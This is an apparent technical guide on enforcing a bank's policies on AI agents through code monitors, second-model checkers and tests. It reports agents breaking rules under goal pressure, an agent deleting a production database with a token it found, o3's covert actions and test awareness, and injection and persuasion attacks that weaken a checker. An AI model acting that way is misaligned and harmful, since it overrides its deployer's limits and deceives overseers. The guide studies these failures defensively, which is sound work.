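| `sum` | What a field of those events adds up to | R3 |

AWS warns that `count` counts events, not people. If the bank ever used it in the third row to require two supervisors to approve a large refund, one supervisor could satisfy the rule by approving twice.

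A rule also has to use the right kind of event. Suppose that transfers have a cap of $5,000, and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. The engine decides on each request before any of the transfers has finished:

| Request | Cap on completed transfers | Cap on requested transfers |
|---|---|---|
| First | Total $0, allowed | Total $2,000, allowed |
| Second | Total $0, allowed | Total $4,000, allowed |
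| Third | Total $0, allowed | Total $6,000, denied |
| Money moved | $6,000 | $4,000 |

The two versions of the rule differ by one word, `response` or `request`, and behave the same when the agent makes one transfer at a time. A bank that tested only single transfers would not find the fault. R3 adds up requests, so it does not have this fault.

Some rules need to look for `response` instead of `request`. If a rule that forbids a transfer within a minute of the previous one looked for requests, each transfer would match its own request and the engine would block them all, so AWS uses `response` here. AWS also uses `response` in its pattern for a single-use approval, which permits an action only if no such action has completed since the last approval. The bank could use this pattern to close a gap in R6, which lets an agent refund the same charge repeatedly for half an hour. But two refunds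 sent together would both pass, since neither would have completed when the engine decides. To prevent this, the bank could add a limit of one refund request per charge in 30 minutes. If the refund tool then failed, the customer would have to wait half an hour, which is probably acceptable.

Dogwood's history covers a single session, which affects caps as described earlier. AWS also limits each engine to 25 rules of this kind and each rule to three temporal operators.

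Its lack of formal analysis is a bigger drawback. For ordinary Cedar rules, a solver can prove, for instance, that none of the bank's permissions allows a refund above $2,500. AWS's tools can't do this for conditions about the past, so the bank has to rely on tests for the four rules that contain them. If the bank writes R1 as a prohibition, it can still prove that its ordinary Cedar rules forbid large refunds, and the proof remains valid however many temporal rules it adds.

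InfoQ reports that the interpreter AWS released in August is for experiments rather than production, and that anyone who builds on it has to supply trustworthy timestamps and authenticated events, and keep each customer's history strictly separate. AWS has since released a local engine for Dogwood and an agent sandbox that uses the engine.

### Duties that blocking cannot enforce

All the rules so far forbid something. The bank also wants its agent to file a dispute whenever a customer reports a wrong charge, but a monitor that can only block actions does little to ensure this. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

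A safety property forbids a "bad thing". Every run that breaks it contains a point after which nothing can put matters right. If *P* is the set of runs that comply, σ is a run, and τ is a finite beginning of it, then

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, \tau \preceq \sigma \;\; \forall \rho :\; \tau\rho \notin P$$

where ρ is any continuation. R3 is a safety property, because once a transfer has taken the total above $50,000, no later event undoes the breach. The monitor only has to block that transfer.

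A liveness property requires a "good thing" to happen eventually. However a run has begun, there is still some way to complete it that complies:

$$\forall \tau \;\; \exists \rho :\; \tau\rho \in P$$

Filing the dispute is a duty of this kind. Suppose a customer reports a wrong charge at 10:00, and by 10:05 the agent has apologised and changed the subject. The agent hasn't broken the rule yet, because it could still file the dispute. The monitor can't make it file by blocking a call, and blocking every call would prevent it from filing at all. Dogwood can't express such duties yet, though InfoQ lists them among the planned features.

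Adding a deadline to a duty lets the bank detect neglect but not prevent it by blocking actions. Under the rule "file the dispute within ten minutes", a duty that arises at 10:00 is definitely breached if no dispute has been filed by 10:10, so the deadline formally makes the rule a safety property. But the breach happens because time passes, which the monitor can't block. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's result by distinguishing events that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

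A monitor also judges only one run at a time, and *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) notes that it generally can't enforce a policy that requires comparing several. For example, it can't check a rule that the bank's customers get the same treatment for the same complaint, because a single conversation doesn't show how other customers were treated.

The usual workaround is to make the duty a condition of a later action. Palumbo and colleagues did this with a programming agent that had to scan its code for security flaws. Their rule blocks the agent from publishing any change it hasn't scanned. In their demonstration, the agent wrote a search function that could have let an attacker send commands to a database. FORGE stopped it from publishing, the scan found the flaw, and the agent repaired the function and published it. This works because the agent can't finish its task without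 publishing. An agent that has apologised to a customer may have no later action to block. The bank could require it to call a tool to close the conversation, and block that call until there is a case ID, but the customer can still hang up first.

Another possibility is a monitor that can do more than block. *AgentSpec* (2025), the earlier rule language for agents, already allowed this. In its own banking example, a request to send $100 to Bob goes through if Bob is a verified family member, and otherwise the agent has to ask the user. A rule can also take effect when the agent finishes its task, and can then call a tool or make the model reconsider. The bank could write:

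```
rule @dispute_filed
trigger agent_finish
check customer_reported_charge
      !dispute_filed
enforce llm_self_examine
end
```

The `customer_reported_charge` condition is harder to check. Software can look up whether a dispute exists, but recognising a complaint means understanding what the customer wrote. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) says that a monitor of this kind can't decide rules about the meaning of free text from the structure of events. The bank would need a classifier or a language model to check that condition, and the check would sometimes be wrong. Making the agent reconsider doesn't ensure that it files the dispute. The rule could call `file_dispute` directly instead, but mistakes in the check would then open disputes for some customers who hadn't complained about anything.

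In tests, *AgentSpec*'s rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code executions and all the hazardous actions of simulated household robots, and added milliseconds of delay. Later systems have mostly improved how rules can refer to earlier events. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which checks a tool call against earlier calls while the model is still generating it, and can require, for example, that a login come first. FORGE added the graph of influences, and Dogwood added the time windows. Dogwood and Agent-C check the calls that an agent proposes, and neither will make a call that the agent leaves out.

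The bank therefore also needs to check for unfiled disputes after the conversation. Each night, a program could list the conversations in which a customer seems to have reported a wrong charge but that have no case ID. Staff would read them the next morning and file the missing disputes, well within the legal deadline. The list can include some false alarms because staff read the conversations before filing anything.

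## Asking the agent or a second model whether a rule is broken

Fixed code is poor at deciding whether a customer has reported a wrong charge or whether a reply amounts to investment advice, because both depend on what someone meant. A language model can at least read the conversation. The cheapest way to use one is to write the rule into the agent's instructions and rely on the agent to follow it. The bank can also have the agent check its own actions, or pay for a second model to check them.

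### Rules that stand only in the instructions

Models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) tested 20 models on writing business reports with up to 500 instructions, each to include a particular word. With 500 instructions, the best model followed 68% of them. A bank has far fewer rules than that, and newer models would probably do better, but R6 is much harder to follow than an instruction to include a word.

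A goal that conflicts with the rules is probably a bigger problem than a long list of rules. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Li and colleagues gave 12 models 40 tasks in which breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint made it easier to reach a performance target. The models broke the constraint in 1.3% to 71.4% of runs, with nine of the 12 between 30% and 50%. Some models judged the same actions unethical when asked about them separately, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain their violations. A bank creates a similar conflict with its refund rules if it tells its agent to resolve as many complaints as possible on the first call.

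Agents also fail without that pressure. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested three models on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-Bench with the company policy in the prompt and nothing to enforce it. GPT 5.4 solved 46% of the tasks on all four attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 48% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 72%. Not every failure was a violation, but in 24 of the tasks the customer wants something the policy forbids. GPT 5.4 and Gemini each failed at least one attempt on six of those.

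The consequences can be severe when the agent has powerful tools. Despite written prohibitions, on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which serves car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page records that the agent's task concerned only the staging environment, a separate copy for testing. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the deletion also removed the backups, and that the founder blamed both the agent and the hosting company, Railway. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to call `volumeDelete`. Because the request had valid credentials, Railway's software executed it as it would have for a person. Railway later recovered the data.

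The agent's instructions contained the prohibition, but its token allowed it to delete volumes, and nothing tied the token's permissions to the instructions. A token without that permission would have prevented the loss however the agent interpreted its instructions.

### The agent's check on its own action

The simplest self-check needs no training. When the agent calls a tool to make a change, the software holds the call, shows the agent the policy again and asks whether to go ahead. Kang and colleagues tried this with GPT 5.4, adding a checklist for the tool being called. The share of airline tasks it solved on all four attempts rose from 46% to 50%, or two more tasks out of 50.

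Developers can also train a model to consult a policy before it answers. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) call their method *Deliberative Alignment*. It works roughly like this:

1. A model answers a large number of requests with the relevant policy text in its prompt, and writes out reasoning that refers to the text.
2. A judge model, which also has the policy, selects the good examples.
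3. The developer removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the policy without seeing it.
4. In a further round of training, the judge scores the model's answers against the policy, and the model learns from the scores.

Some of the best evidence for the method comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), in which Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 on a policy against covert actions, such as hiding or misreporting what it had done. Covert actions fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. However, the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions, so the improvement may be smaller in ordinary use.

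This kind of training suits policies that apply to every deployer and rarely change. A bank that raises its refund limit from $2,500 to $3,000 can edit a line of code or a prompt in a minute, and would not want to wait for the developer to retrain the model.

An agent can also be trained to admit afterwards that it broke a rule. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a second output, the confession, reporting whether it had followed its instructions. The training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a violation doesn't lower the answer's score, so the model gains no reward by hiding what it did to earn a high score.

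In tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model both broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. The failures to confess were largely cases where the model hadn't recognised its mistake. A confession also comes after the refund has gone out, so the bank can use it to choose which conversations staff should read, but not to replace a check before the action.

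The main objection to all these methods is that the error that causes a violation can also cause the check to miss it. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 40 of every 1,000 refunds and its self-check catches 90% of violations (the figures are invented). If the check's mistakes are independent of the agent's, four violations get through. But if half of the 40 come from misreading R6, for example as allowing an approval for any charge, the agent will misread R6 the same way when it checks. All 20 of those then get through, along with two of the others.

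The objection is weaker for slips than for misunderstandings. An agent that forgot to ask for confirmation may well notice when the software shows it the policy again. A violation committed under pressure to reach a goal might also become obvious when the only question is whether the action was acceptable, as it did in the tests by Li and colleagues. But they asked that question separately, whereas an agent in the middle of its task still has the goal and the reasoning that led to the action in its context.

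### A second model that reads the conversation

PolicyGuard, the system that Kang and colleagues built, puts a second model between the agent and its tools. Suppose that an airline's agent requests a booking without having offered travel insurance or asked the customer to confirm:

1. The software suspends the call because a booking changes the airline's records. Lookups go through unchecked.
2. It sends the second model the proposed call with its arguments, the full written policy, a checklist for the booking tool, and the conversation so far, including earlier tool results. The instructions for the second model say that only tool results can establish facts such as a customer's membership level, whatever the customer claims.
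3. The second model marks each item on the checklist as met or not met. Here, the insurance offer and the confirmation are missing.
4. It gives a verdict, which is to pass or block the call. An unmet item doesn't automatically lead to a block, because the checklist is only a guide and the policy takes precedence.
5. The software blocks the booking and gives the agent a message of one to three sentences that explains what to do next. The agent then offers the insurance, asks for confirmation and tries again.

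In the main test, the second model was always the same model as the agent, so a stronger checker can't explain the results. Kang and colleagues compared it with the Python guards that IBM's method generates, described earlier. These inspect the arguments of a call and can look up records, but they don't see the conversation. The table gives the share of the 50 airline tasks that each agent solved on all four attempts:

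| Agent | Policy in the prompt only | IBM's code guards | Second model, policy only | Second model, policy and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 74% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 50% | 60% |

With the checklist, pass^4 rose by 12, 6 and 12 percentage points. The self-check used the same model, policy and checklist as the full system, but with GPT 5.4 it gained only four points, compared with 12 for the second model. A fresh reading of the conversation therefore seems to help even when the model is the same. However, the difference is only four tasks, and the team tried only one form of self-check on one agent.

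Almost all the improvement came from refusals. With PolicyGuard, every agent handled all 24 forbidden requests correctly on all four attempts. On the 26 tasks where the agent had to change something, the number solved every time stayed at five for GPT 5.4 and six for Gemini, and rose from 13 to 15 for Claude. A bank using such a checker could expect fewer wrong transfers, but not noticeably better service.

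Across the three agents combined, 20 tasks went from failing to passing and five went from passing to failing, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (*p* = 0.003). The results for single models are less certain. Gemini's gain of 12 points has a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 26. GPT 5.4 gained one task out of 114 in each of the two other customer-service domains.

The code guards did badly because they blocked too many calls. They stopped 71% to 79% of the calls that would have changed something, compared with 37% to 58% for PolicyGuard, and the number of action tasks that Claude solved every time fell from 13 of 26 to five. The code returned fixed error messages, which often led the agent to retry with other arguments. These results are evidence against one set of generated guards, not against code in general, since FORGE's rules raised success on the same airline tasks with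 other models.

#### Why the conversation matters

When the team removed the dialogue from the second model's input, leaving the policy and the tool results, the agent completed none of the action tasks in 104 runs. The second model blocked every change because it couldn't tell whether the customer had agreed to it. With the dialogue and no checklist, the agent completed 26% of the tasks.

No amount of extra reasoning can make up for a missing conversation, as a short calculation shows. Let *A* be the proposed call, *H* the history before it, and *p* the probability that the call complies, given both. A checker states a probability that the call complies, and the square of the distance from the truth (1 or 0) measures its error. The lowest average error that a checker can reach if it sees only *A* is

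$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(p \mid A)]$$

The left-hand term is the error that remains even with the full history, and the right-hand term is the error added by not seeing it. For example, the bank allows the agent's transfer of $5,000 to a brokerage account if the customer chose the amount and forbids it if the agent did. If each happens half of the time and the conversation always reveals which, then *p* is either 1 or 0 and the left-hand term is zero. The right-hand term is ¼, the same as the error of a checker that always answers "50%".

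The formula doesn't mean that a checker with the whole conversation will read it correctly.

#### What PolicyGuard got wrong

Kang and colleagues examined some of the errors by hand. In one case, the second model approved a payment because the agent had claimed that a gift card with a $200 balance covered a $192 fare difference. In another, it approved a booking for a flight that didn't exist on that date. The airline's own software rejected both calls, so no harm followed. But the second model had picked up the agent's mistakes from the conversation, so the objection to self-checks applies to a second model too. Its instructions warned it about unsupported claims by the customer, but these claims came from the agent.

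The checker also blocked valid calls. One customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the checker, running on Gemini, rejected this because it wasn't the literal word "yes". Gemini solved that task on all four attempts without the checker, but only once with it. In another task, the checker required a formal offer of insurance after the customer had already declined it.

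Part of the cause was the checklist, which GPT 5.4 had written from the airline's policy. The team found that it stated 34 of the policy's 43 requirements exactly, covered eight partly and left out one. It also listed a free allowance of three bags instead of four for some customers, and required the agent to tell customers some facts that the policy only stated. Keeping the original policy in the prompt limits the damage, but the second model may still follow the checklist where it conflicts with the policy.

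Attempts at persuasion made the checker less effective, but it still helped. When simulated customers insisted that a supervisor had already approved the request, the number of forbidden requests that GPT 5.4 handled correctly on every attempt fell from 24 to 21, compared with 18 without the checker. A false claim to have completed the identity check in an earlier turn lowered the number to 23, and a fake administrator's note hidden in tool results lowered it to 22.

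The checks add little to the cost of a conversation but make it considerably longer. With GPT 5.4, they raised the average cost from about 5.4 to 6.5 cents and the average length from 32 to 45 seconds. With Gemini, the average length rose from 68 to 112 seconds. A smaller and faster checker, GPT 5.4-mini, removed almost all the delay for the GPT 5.4 agent and kept half of the gain, with 52% of tasks solved on all four attempts. An eight-second pause before each transfer is probably tolerable in a typed chat but would be awkward on the phone.

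### Checking the procedure at every turn

PolicyGuard runs only when the agent tries to change something, so, like a monitor made of code, it misses cases where the agent fails to do something it should. The same researchers addressed this two months later in *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), where a model turns the company policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, finding out what they want and checking whether they are entitled to it. Each time the customer writes, a second model reads the conversation, works out which steps are complete, and tells the agent what to do next.

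With GPT 5.4 in both roles, average pass^4 over the airline, retail and telecom tasks rose from 42% to 62%. Most of the gain came from telecom, where pass^4 rose from 19% to 61%, while PolicyGuard had reached only 20%. Telecom support mostly means guiding customers through repairs on their own phones in a set order, and in much of that work the agent makes no change that PolicyGuard could intercept. In retail, pass^4 rose by only about two points.

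Giving the graph to the agent itself worked much worse than having a second model follow it. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, the share the agent solved on every attempt was 25.0% with no help, 32.5% with the graph in its own prompt, and 67.5% with a second model following the graph. On 40 retail tasks, putting the graph in the agent's prompt lowered this share from 57.5% to 35.0%, perhaps because it made the instructions longer and harder to follow.

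For the bank, a guide like this could detect a customer's complaint about a charge and remind the agent to call `file_dispute` while the customer is still there. It shouldn't be the only protection for transfers, though, because PolicyGuide intercepts only the first unauthorised change after each customer message. An agent that ignored the advice and repeated the call before the customer wrote again would succeed.

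### How well judges find planted violations

Task success is only an indirect measure of how good a judge is. To measure this directly, researchers need conversations in which they know which rule the agent broke and where. Marking violations in real conversations by hand is expensive, so in *COMPLIBENCH*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted the violations themselves.

The researchers started from the guidelines of real contact centres and used language models to write more. A simulated agent then talked to a simulated customer, using a copy of the guidelines that software had altered. The software had replaced 30% of the steps in the procedure and, in half of the conversations, also one "if this happens, do that" rule. For example, the agent might have to transfer a customer who asks for a person under the real guideline, but keep helping under the altered one. Whenever the agent follows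 the altered version, the researchers know which rule it broke and in which turn.

The planted violations had to be hard to find. When the software searched for altered guidelines, it kept only those for which one judge confirmed that the agent's reply had changed and another judge, reading the original guideline, missed the violation. The results therefore probably understate how often a judge would catch an ordinary, careless breach.

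The finished benchmark has 318 conversations about airlines, healthcare and insurance, with an average of 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations. For each turn, the judge has to name the guideline that applies and say whether the agent broke it. The table gives the lowest and highest scores over the three fields:

| Judge | Violations it flagged | Conversations with every turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 49–57% |
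| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 26–32% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The right-hand column applies a severe test, which makes its results look alarming. A judge that gets 92% of turns right, with independent errors, would get every turn right in only about 25% of 16.6-turn conversations. The test also counts a conversation as wrong if the judge correctly finds no violation but names the wrong guideline. The middle column matters more to a bank that wants to stop a bad transfer. There, the best judge missed between 5% and 10% of violations.

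The small model's improvement is the most useful result for a deployer. After Yang and colleagues trained it on 1,400 airline examples with reasoning copied from GPT-5, it found more violations than GPT-5 in all three fields, including the two it hadn't trained on. It beat Gemini 3 Pro only on whole airline conversations. The training and test conversations came from the same software, so the small model may also have learned to recognise how that software plants violations. A bank would have to test such a judge on its own calls before trusting it.

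When the team reviewed GPT-5's errors by hand, the most common was matching a turn to the wrong guideline. This accounted for 57% of its errors on turns where the agent had complied and 70% on turns where it hadn't. In the remaining errors, GPT-5 was too strict on compliant turns, for example demanding exact wording where the guideline allowed a paraphrase, and too lenient on violations, where it accepted something similar to the required action, such as continuing to help a customer whom the agent should have transferred to a person. Making the judge stricter overall would catch more violations but also wrongly flag more compliant turns.

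A bank can avoid some of the wrong matches by showing the judge only the rules that concern the agent's current action. For example, the software can show a rule about refunds only when the agent calls `issue_refund`.

### Google's semantic governance

Google's semantic governance, the model judge from the marketing example, was in preview as of November 2026. According to Google Cloud, when the agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway intercepts the response and sends it to the judge along with the user's request, the chat history, the list of tools and the deployer's rules. A deployer can apply a rule to everything the agent does or to one tool, in which case the judge considers it only for calls to that tool.

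The judge applies two tests, and a tool call has to pass both. The first is whether the call matches what the user asked for. If a user wants a summary of her calendar and the agent proposes to send an email, the judge should deny the email. This test needs no rules, and it runs unless the deployer switches it off. The second is whether the call follows the deployer's rules. If these forbid automatic refunds above $75, the judge should deny a refund of $89. After a denial, the agent receives the reason in place of the tool call, so it can explain the decision to the user.

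Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, describes Google's example of an agent for a finance team. It can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its only rule is that, before the earnings release, unreleased quarterly results may go only to the company's own addresses, whatever anyone says about confidentiality agreements, urgency or seniority. Google gives three cases:

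- The agent emails the results to the company's controller. The judge allows it.
- The agent emails them to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail address. The judge denies it because of the rule.
- The agent reads a planning document with a hidden instruction to delete the drafts in a folder of forecasts. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

The rule is worded better than the one in the marketing example because it lists the excuses that don't count, which leaves the judge less room to accept one. The third case shows why the test for intent is useful, since nobody had written a rule about deleting forecasts. But that test is only as clear as the request. If a user tells the agent to process her email and do whatever seems necessary, almost any action could match. The test also wouldn't help the bank's customer who was told by a fake fraud officer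 to move $45,000, because she really is asking for the transfer.

Google warns that verdicts come from a language model and may vary. Deepti Sehrawat, a Google software engineer whom Pogorelec quotes, advises deployers to review the verdicts before enforcing them and to keep their other controls. Because the judge can't look up facts such as the date of the earnings release, a deployer also has to put them in the agent's instructions and update the date every quarter.

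Another limitation is that the judge doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which reach the agent piece by piece while the model is still producing them. Chat software often streams replies so that they appear sooner. If the bank's programmers turned on streaming for that reason, tool calls in those responses would go unchecked, even though the rules would still look active.

### Which rules suit code and which suit a model

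The case for code is strongest where a mistake would be expensive. If it receives true facts and intercepts every action, code such as FORGE's returns the same verdict every time, and no customer can talk it into an exception. It takes less than a millisecond, while PolicyGuard's second model took about eight seconds with GPT 5.4. Code is also easier to examine after a mistake, because the bank can point to the line that allowed the refund. A model judge produces only written reasons, which may not be what determined the verdict.

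Those who favour a model reply that code can't express many of the rules that matter. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of the airline policy's 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup, so code can't check them from a call's arguments alone. By their labels, however, ten of the 29 need only the result of a lookup, such as whether any flight in a booking has already departed. A monitor that keeps a log, like FORGE or the one behind Dogwood, can use such results. The other 19, or 44% of all the requirements, depend at least partly on what somebody said.

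Code can attempt these too, but crudely. FORGE's published airline policy recognises a customer's confirmation by searching for keywords. A search for "yes" would miss "sure, book it" and accept "yes, but not that flight". A model usually understands both, but it can also be more literal than a person would be, as Gemini was when it rejected a customer's clear confirmation.

The other argument for a model is that it reads the rule as written, which avoids errors in translating the rule into code. A compliance officer can also change the rule without a programmer. Google Cloud recommends its judge for rules that change often or are too complicated to program. This advantage is limited, because models disagree about wording and the bank still has to settle what the rule means. PolicyGuard also worked best with a checklist, which was itself a translation of the rules and contained errors.

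Some rules don't need to go wholly to one side. Google's finance rule combines two questions. Whether a message contains unreleased results requires reading it, but whether an address ends in the company's domain is a comparison that code never gets wrong. The bank can use a model to establish the one fact that requires judgement and let code do the rest:

| Rule or duty | What a model establishes | What code checks |
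|---|---|---|
| R1, R2, R3, R4 and R6 | Nothing | Amounts, times, counts and recorded tool results |
| R5 | Whether an unusual phrasing, such as a number written out in words, is a Social Security number | The customer's own number, and any score above the threshold |
| Do not give investment advice or decide for a customer how much to invest | Whether a reply recommends an investment, and who chose the amount of a transfer | That the model has checked each reply and each transfer to a brokerage account |
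| File a dispute when a customer reports a wrong charge | Whether the customer has reported one | Whether the conversation has a case ID |

With this division, the model answers a narrow question, and staff can score its answers against their own. "Has this customer reported a charge as wrong?" is easier to test than "Does this conversation comply with our policy?"

Where code and a model both check an action, the model may block an action the code allowed but may not allow one the code blocked. Code should therefore run first, so that a refund above the limit is rejected without an eight-second wait for the model. Using two checks also increases false blocks. If each check wrongly stops 5% of honest requests, and they stop mostly different ones, together they stop nearly 10%. It therefore makes sense to use the model only for actions where its question matters, and to send what it blocks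 to a colleague when the customer is waiting.

The bank also has to decide what the agent does when the second model is down or returns a garbled reply. The agent can go ahead with a balance lookup, but a transfer to a new account should wait. Otherwise, an attacker could get past the second model by making it fail.

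## Testing the rules before and after they take effect

The bank now has rules, code that enforces most of them, and a second model for the questions that code can't answer. A mistake anywhere in this arrangement could stop every transfer or let a bad one through. The bank can look for mistakes in this order:

1. Turn the worked examples into test cases, each with the verdict that the bank expects.
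2. Run the tests, correct the rules or the code, and run them again.
3. Do a dry run, in which the checker evaluates live calls and logs its verdicts but blocks nothing.
4. Enforce the rules.
5. After each incident, revise the rules, add the incident to the tests and repeat the earlier steps.

### From worked examples to test cases

People can fill in what a worked example leaves out, but a program can't. A test case for R6 needs the session's history, the time and arguments of the new call, and the expected verdict. Here a supervisor approved charge 118 at 10:00 UTC and has approved nothing else:

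| Call to `issue_refund` | Expected verdict | Mistake that the test would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| $800 for charge 118 at 10:20 | Allowed | The code blocks every large refund |
| $800 for charge 119 at 10:20 | Denied | The code ignores the charge ID |
| $800 for charge 118 at 10:31 | Denied | Approvals never expire |
| $500 for charge 119 at 10:20 | Allowed | The code has "at least $500" instead of "more than $500" |
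| $2,600 for charge 118 at 10:20 | Denied | Approval overrides the limit in R1 |

Each test needs its own copy of the session, or R4 could start blocking refunds partway through the tests. One run per case is enough for rules checked by code, but the bank should run each case several times when a model judges it.

These cases test only the checker. To test the agent too, the bank has to give it imitation tools that move no money. Microsoft describes such a test for a refund agent. The agent calls `submit_refund`, the call times out, and the agent can't tell whether the refund went through. If it tries again, the customer may get the money twice, and the agent's final message won't show it. The test therefore includes a ledger that resets before each run. A program counts the calls to `submit_refund` and compares the ledger with what the agent told the customer. The bank needs this test because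 R6 would let the second refund through while the approval is still valid.

Someone also has to think of the test cases. According to Microsoft, the airline Gulf Air generated about 10,000 candidate questions before it launched two agents in November, and ran a selection of them, mostly in batches of 100. Colleagues who took a different approach then found problems that the original tests had missed. The bank could likewise ask call-centre staff who didn't help write the rules to look for cases where the rules fail.

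In June, Microsoft (2026) released ASSERT, an open-source tool that can help with cases involving whole conversations. Microsoft explains in *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* that the tool turns a written policy into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which staff can edit. It then generates test conversations, runs the agent on them and has a model judge score the results. The judges typically agreed with human reviewers in 80–90% of cases, and the reviewers agreed with each other in about 90%. Microsoft warns that generated conversations can miss failures that occur only in real use, and that a good result doesn't certify compliance.

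### Scoring conversations with a rubric

ASSERT is also the basis for one of three kinds of rubric evaluator that Microsoft presented in November 2026. A rubric is a list of criteria that a model judge uses to score an agent's replies or conversations.

- A quality rubric applies the same criteria to every conversation. The judge either rates each criterion from 1 to 5 or marks it as passed or failed.
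- A safety rubric produces two separate verdicts: whether the agent did something the policy forbids, and whether it refused something the policy allows.
- A task-level rubric applies to one case. If a reviewer notices that a reply about a refund left out the 30-day deadline, that note becomes a test of whether the agent's next version mentions it.

The safety rubric gives separate verdicts on policy violations and needless refusals, because an agent can avoid every violation by refusing anything doubtful. In Microsoft's example, a travel-planning agent violated policy in 60% of cases and refused needlessly in 40%, across the same five scenarios. A single combined score would have hidden that the agent was both too lax and too strict.

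A quality rubric with ratings can hide a violation as well. Microsoft's *Rubric evaluators (preview)* gives the example of a restaurant agent that may not book tables for more than eight people. This rule belongs to a criterion with a weight of 5, out of a total of 31 for all six criteria. The overall score is the weighted average rating divided by 5, and by default a score of 0.5 is enough to pass. If an agent books a table for 12, it might get the lowest rating on that criterion and the highest on the other five:

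$$\frac{5\times 1 + 26\times 5}{31\times 5} = \frac{135}{155} \approx 0.87$$

The agent passes easily despite breaking the rule. In Microsoft's version of the case, the agent fails, but only because the judge also gave it low ratings on the other criteria. The pass-or-fail version suits the bank's rules better because every applicable check has to pass.

Rubric evaluators measure what an agent did but don't block anything. Their scores depend on the judging model, and Microsoft advises against using GPT-4o mini for judging.

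### Repairing a policy from its failed tests

Amazon has automated part of the work of correcting a policy, though not for rules about tool calls. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced two workflows in June for a product that uses formal logic to check whether a model's written answers agree with a policy. In the first, the deployer writes tests in ordinary language, and the software works out how to change the policy to pass them. The second refines the descriptions of the policy's terms, for deployers who often get ambiguous translations from language into logic. The bank might use this product to check what its agent tells customers about fees, but it would have to repair its Dogwood rules another way.

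A repair based on tests can go wrong if a test is wrong or there are too few tests. Suppose R6 fails only one test, in which it should have allowed an approved $800 refund. Raising its threshold from $500 to $800 would make the test pass without fixing the fault. The bank should therefore set some cases aside and use them only to check the finished rule. Microsoft recommends this for changes to an agent, and advises keeping all requests from one incident in the same group. Otherwise the final check may include near-copies of cases that guided the repair.

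### What a clean test proves

If the agent breaks no rules in a test, the number of trials determines how much the bank can conclude. Let *p* be the probability of a violation in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For large *n*, this is about 3/*n*. The last column applies the limit to an agent that issues 2,000 refunds a day:

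| Independent trials without a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate | Violations a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 900 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 190 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

An agent that breaks the rule almost half the time can still pass five trials in a row. A check written in code always gives the same result for a given call, so tests reveal its errors only if they include the kinds of call it gets wrong.

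Running one task 300 times doesn't give the bank 300 independent trials, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. On the airline tasks in FORGE's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 had a pass^1 of 78.5% without enforcement. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, pass^4 would have been 38% (0.785⁴). It was 64%, because the agent solved some tasks reliably and often failed others. In one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analytical work, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three attempts at every task it solved at all, so the second and third attempts added no information.

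Violations probably cluster in the same way. Suppose the bank's 300 clean trials are four attempts at each of 75 tasks. The upper limit is 1% if all the attempts are independent, but 3.9% if attempts at the same task always turn out alike. The right figure is somewhere in between, and 300 different tasks would have been better.

Some repetition is still useful, because an agent can handle a case correctly once and fail the next time. *Skill Roulette* (2026) cites CAR-bench, where leading agents succeeded on all three attempts at less than half of the tasks in the hardest category, although they succeeded at least once on a larger share. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that repeated runs were more consistent in the sequence of tools they used (a score of 0.87) than in the arguments they gave those tools (0.69). The bank should therefore concentrate its repeats on rules about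 amounts and text, such as R1 and R5.

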